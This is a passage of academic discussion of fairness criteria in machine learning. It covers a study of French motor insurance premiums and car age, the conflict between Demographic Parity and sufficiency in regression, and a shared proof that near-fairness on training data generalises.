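They tested this on 678,013 French motor insurance policies, comparing owners of cars under ten years old with owners of older cars. A model that ignored the car's age put owners of newer cars at a systematic disadvantage. Adding the car's age to the model removed the disadvantage and slightly improved the predictions. Demographic Parity would instead require premiums to be independent of the car's age.

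This is a good argument against using one criterion for every purpose, but not for using one criterion for each type of machine learning. Fukuchi's Demographic Parity and Baumann and Loi's sufficiency are both criteria for regression, and the same premiums can satisfy one and violate the other. Baumann and Loi also accept that health insurance may be different, because there may be moral reasons for healthier people to subsidise others. Clustering also needs different criteria for the two uses Abbasi and colleagues describe, sorting people and finding them representatives.

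Different criteria can share a mathematical form. Baumann and colleagues show that their framework includes sufficiency when the prediction itself is the claim differentiator. A shared form also allows one proof to cover several criteria. Hossain and colleagues use a single proof to show that, for several criteria including Demographic Parity and Equal Opportunity, a classifier that is nearly fair on enough training data is very likely to be nearly fair for new people. The data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs of groups, so an analyst can check a very large number of pairs without an impractical amount of data.
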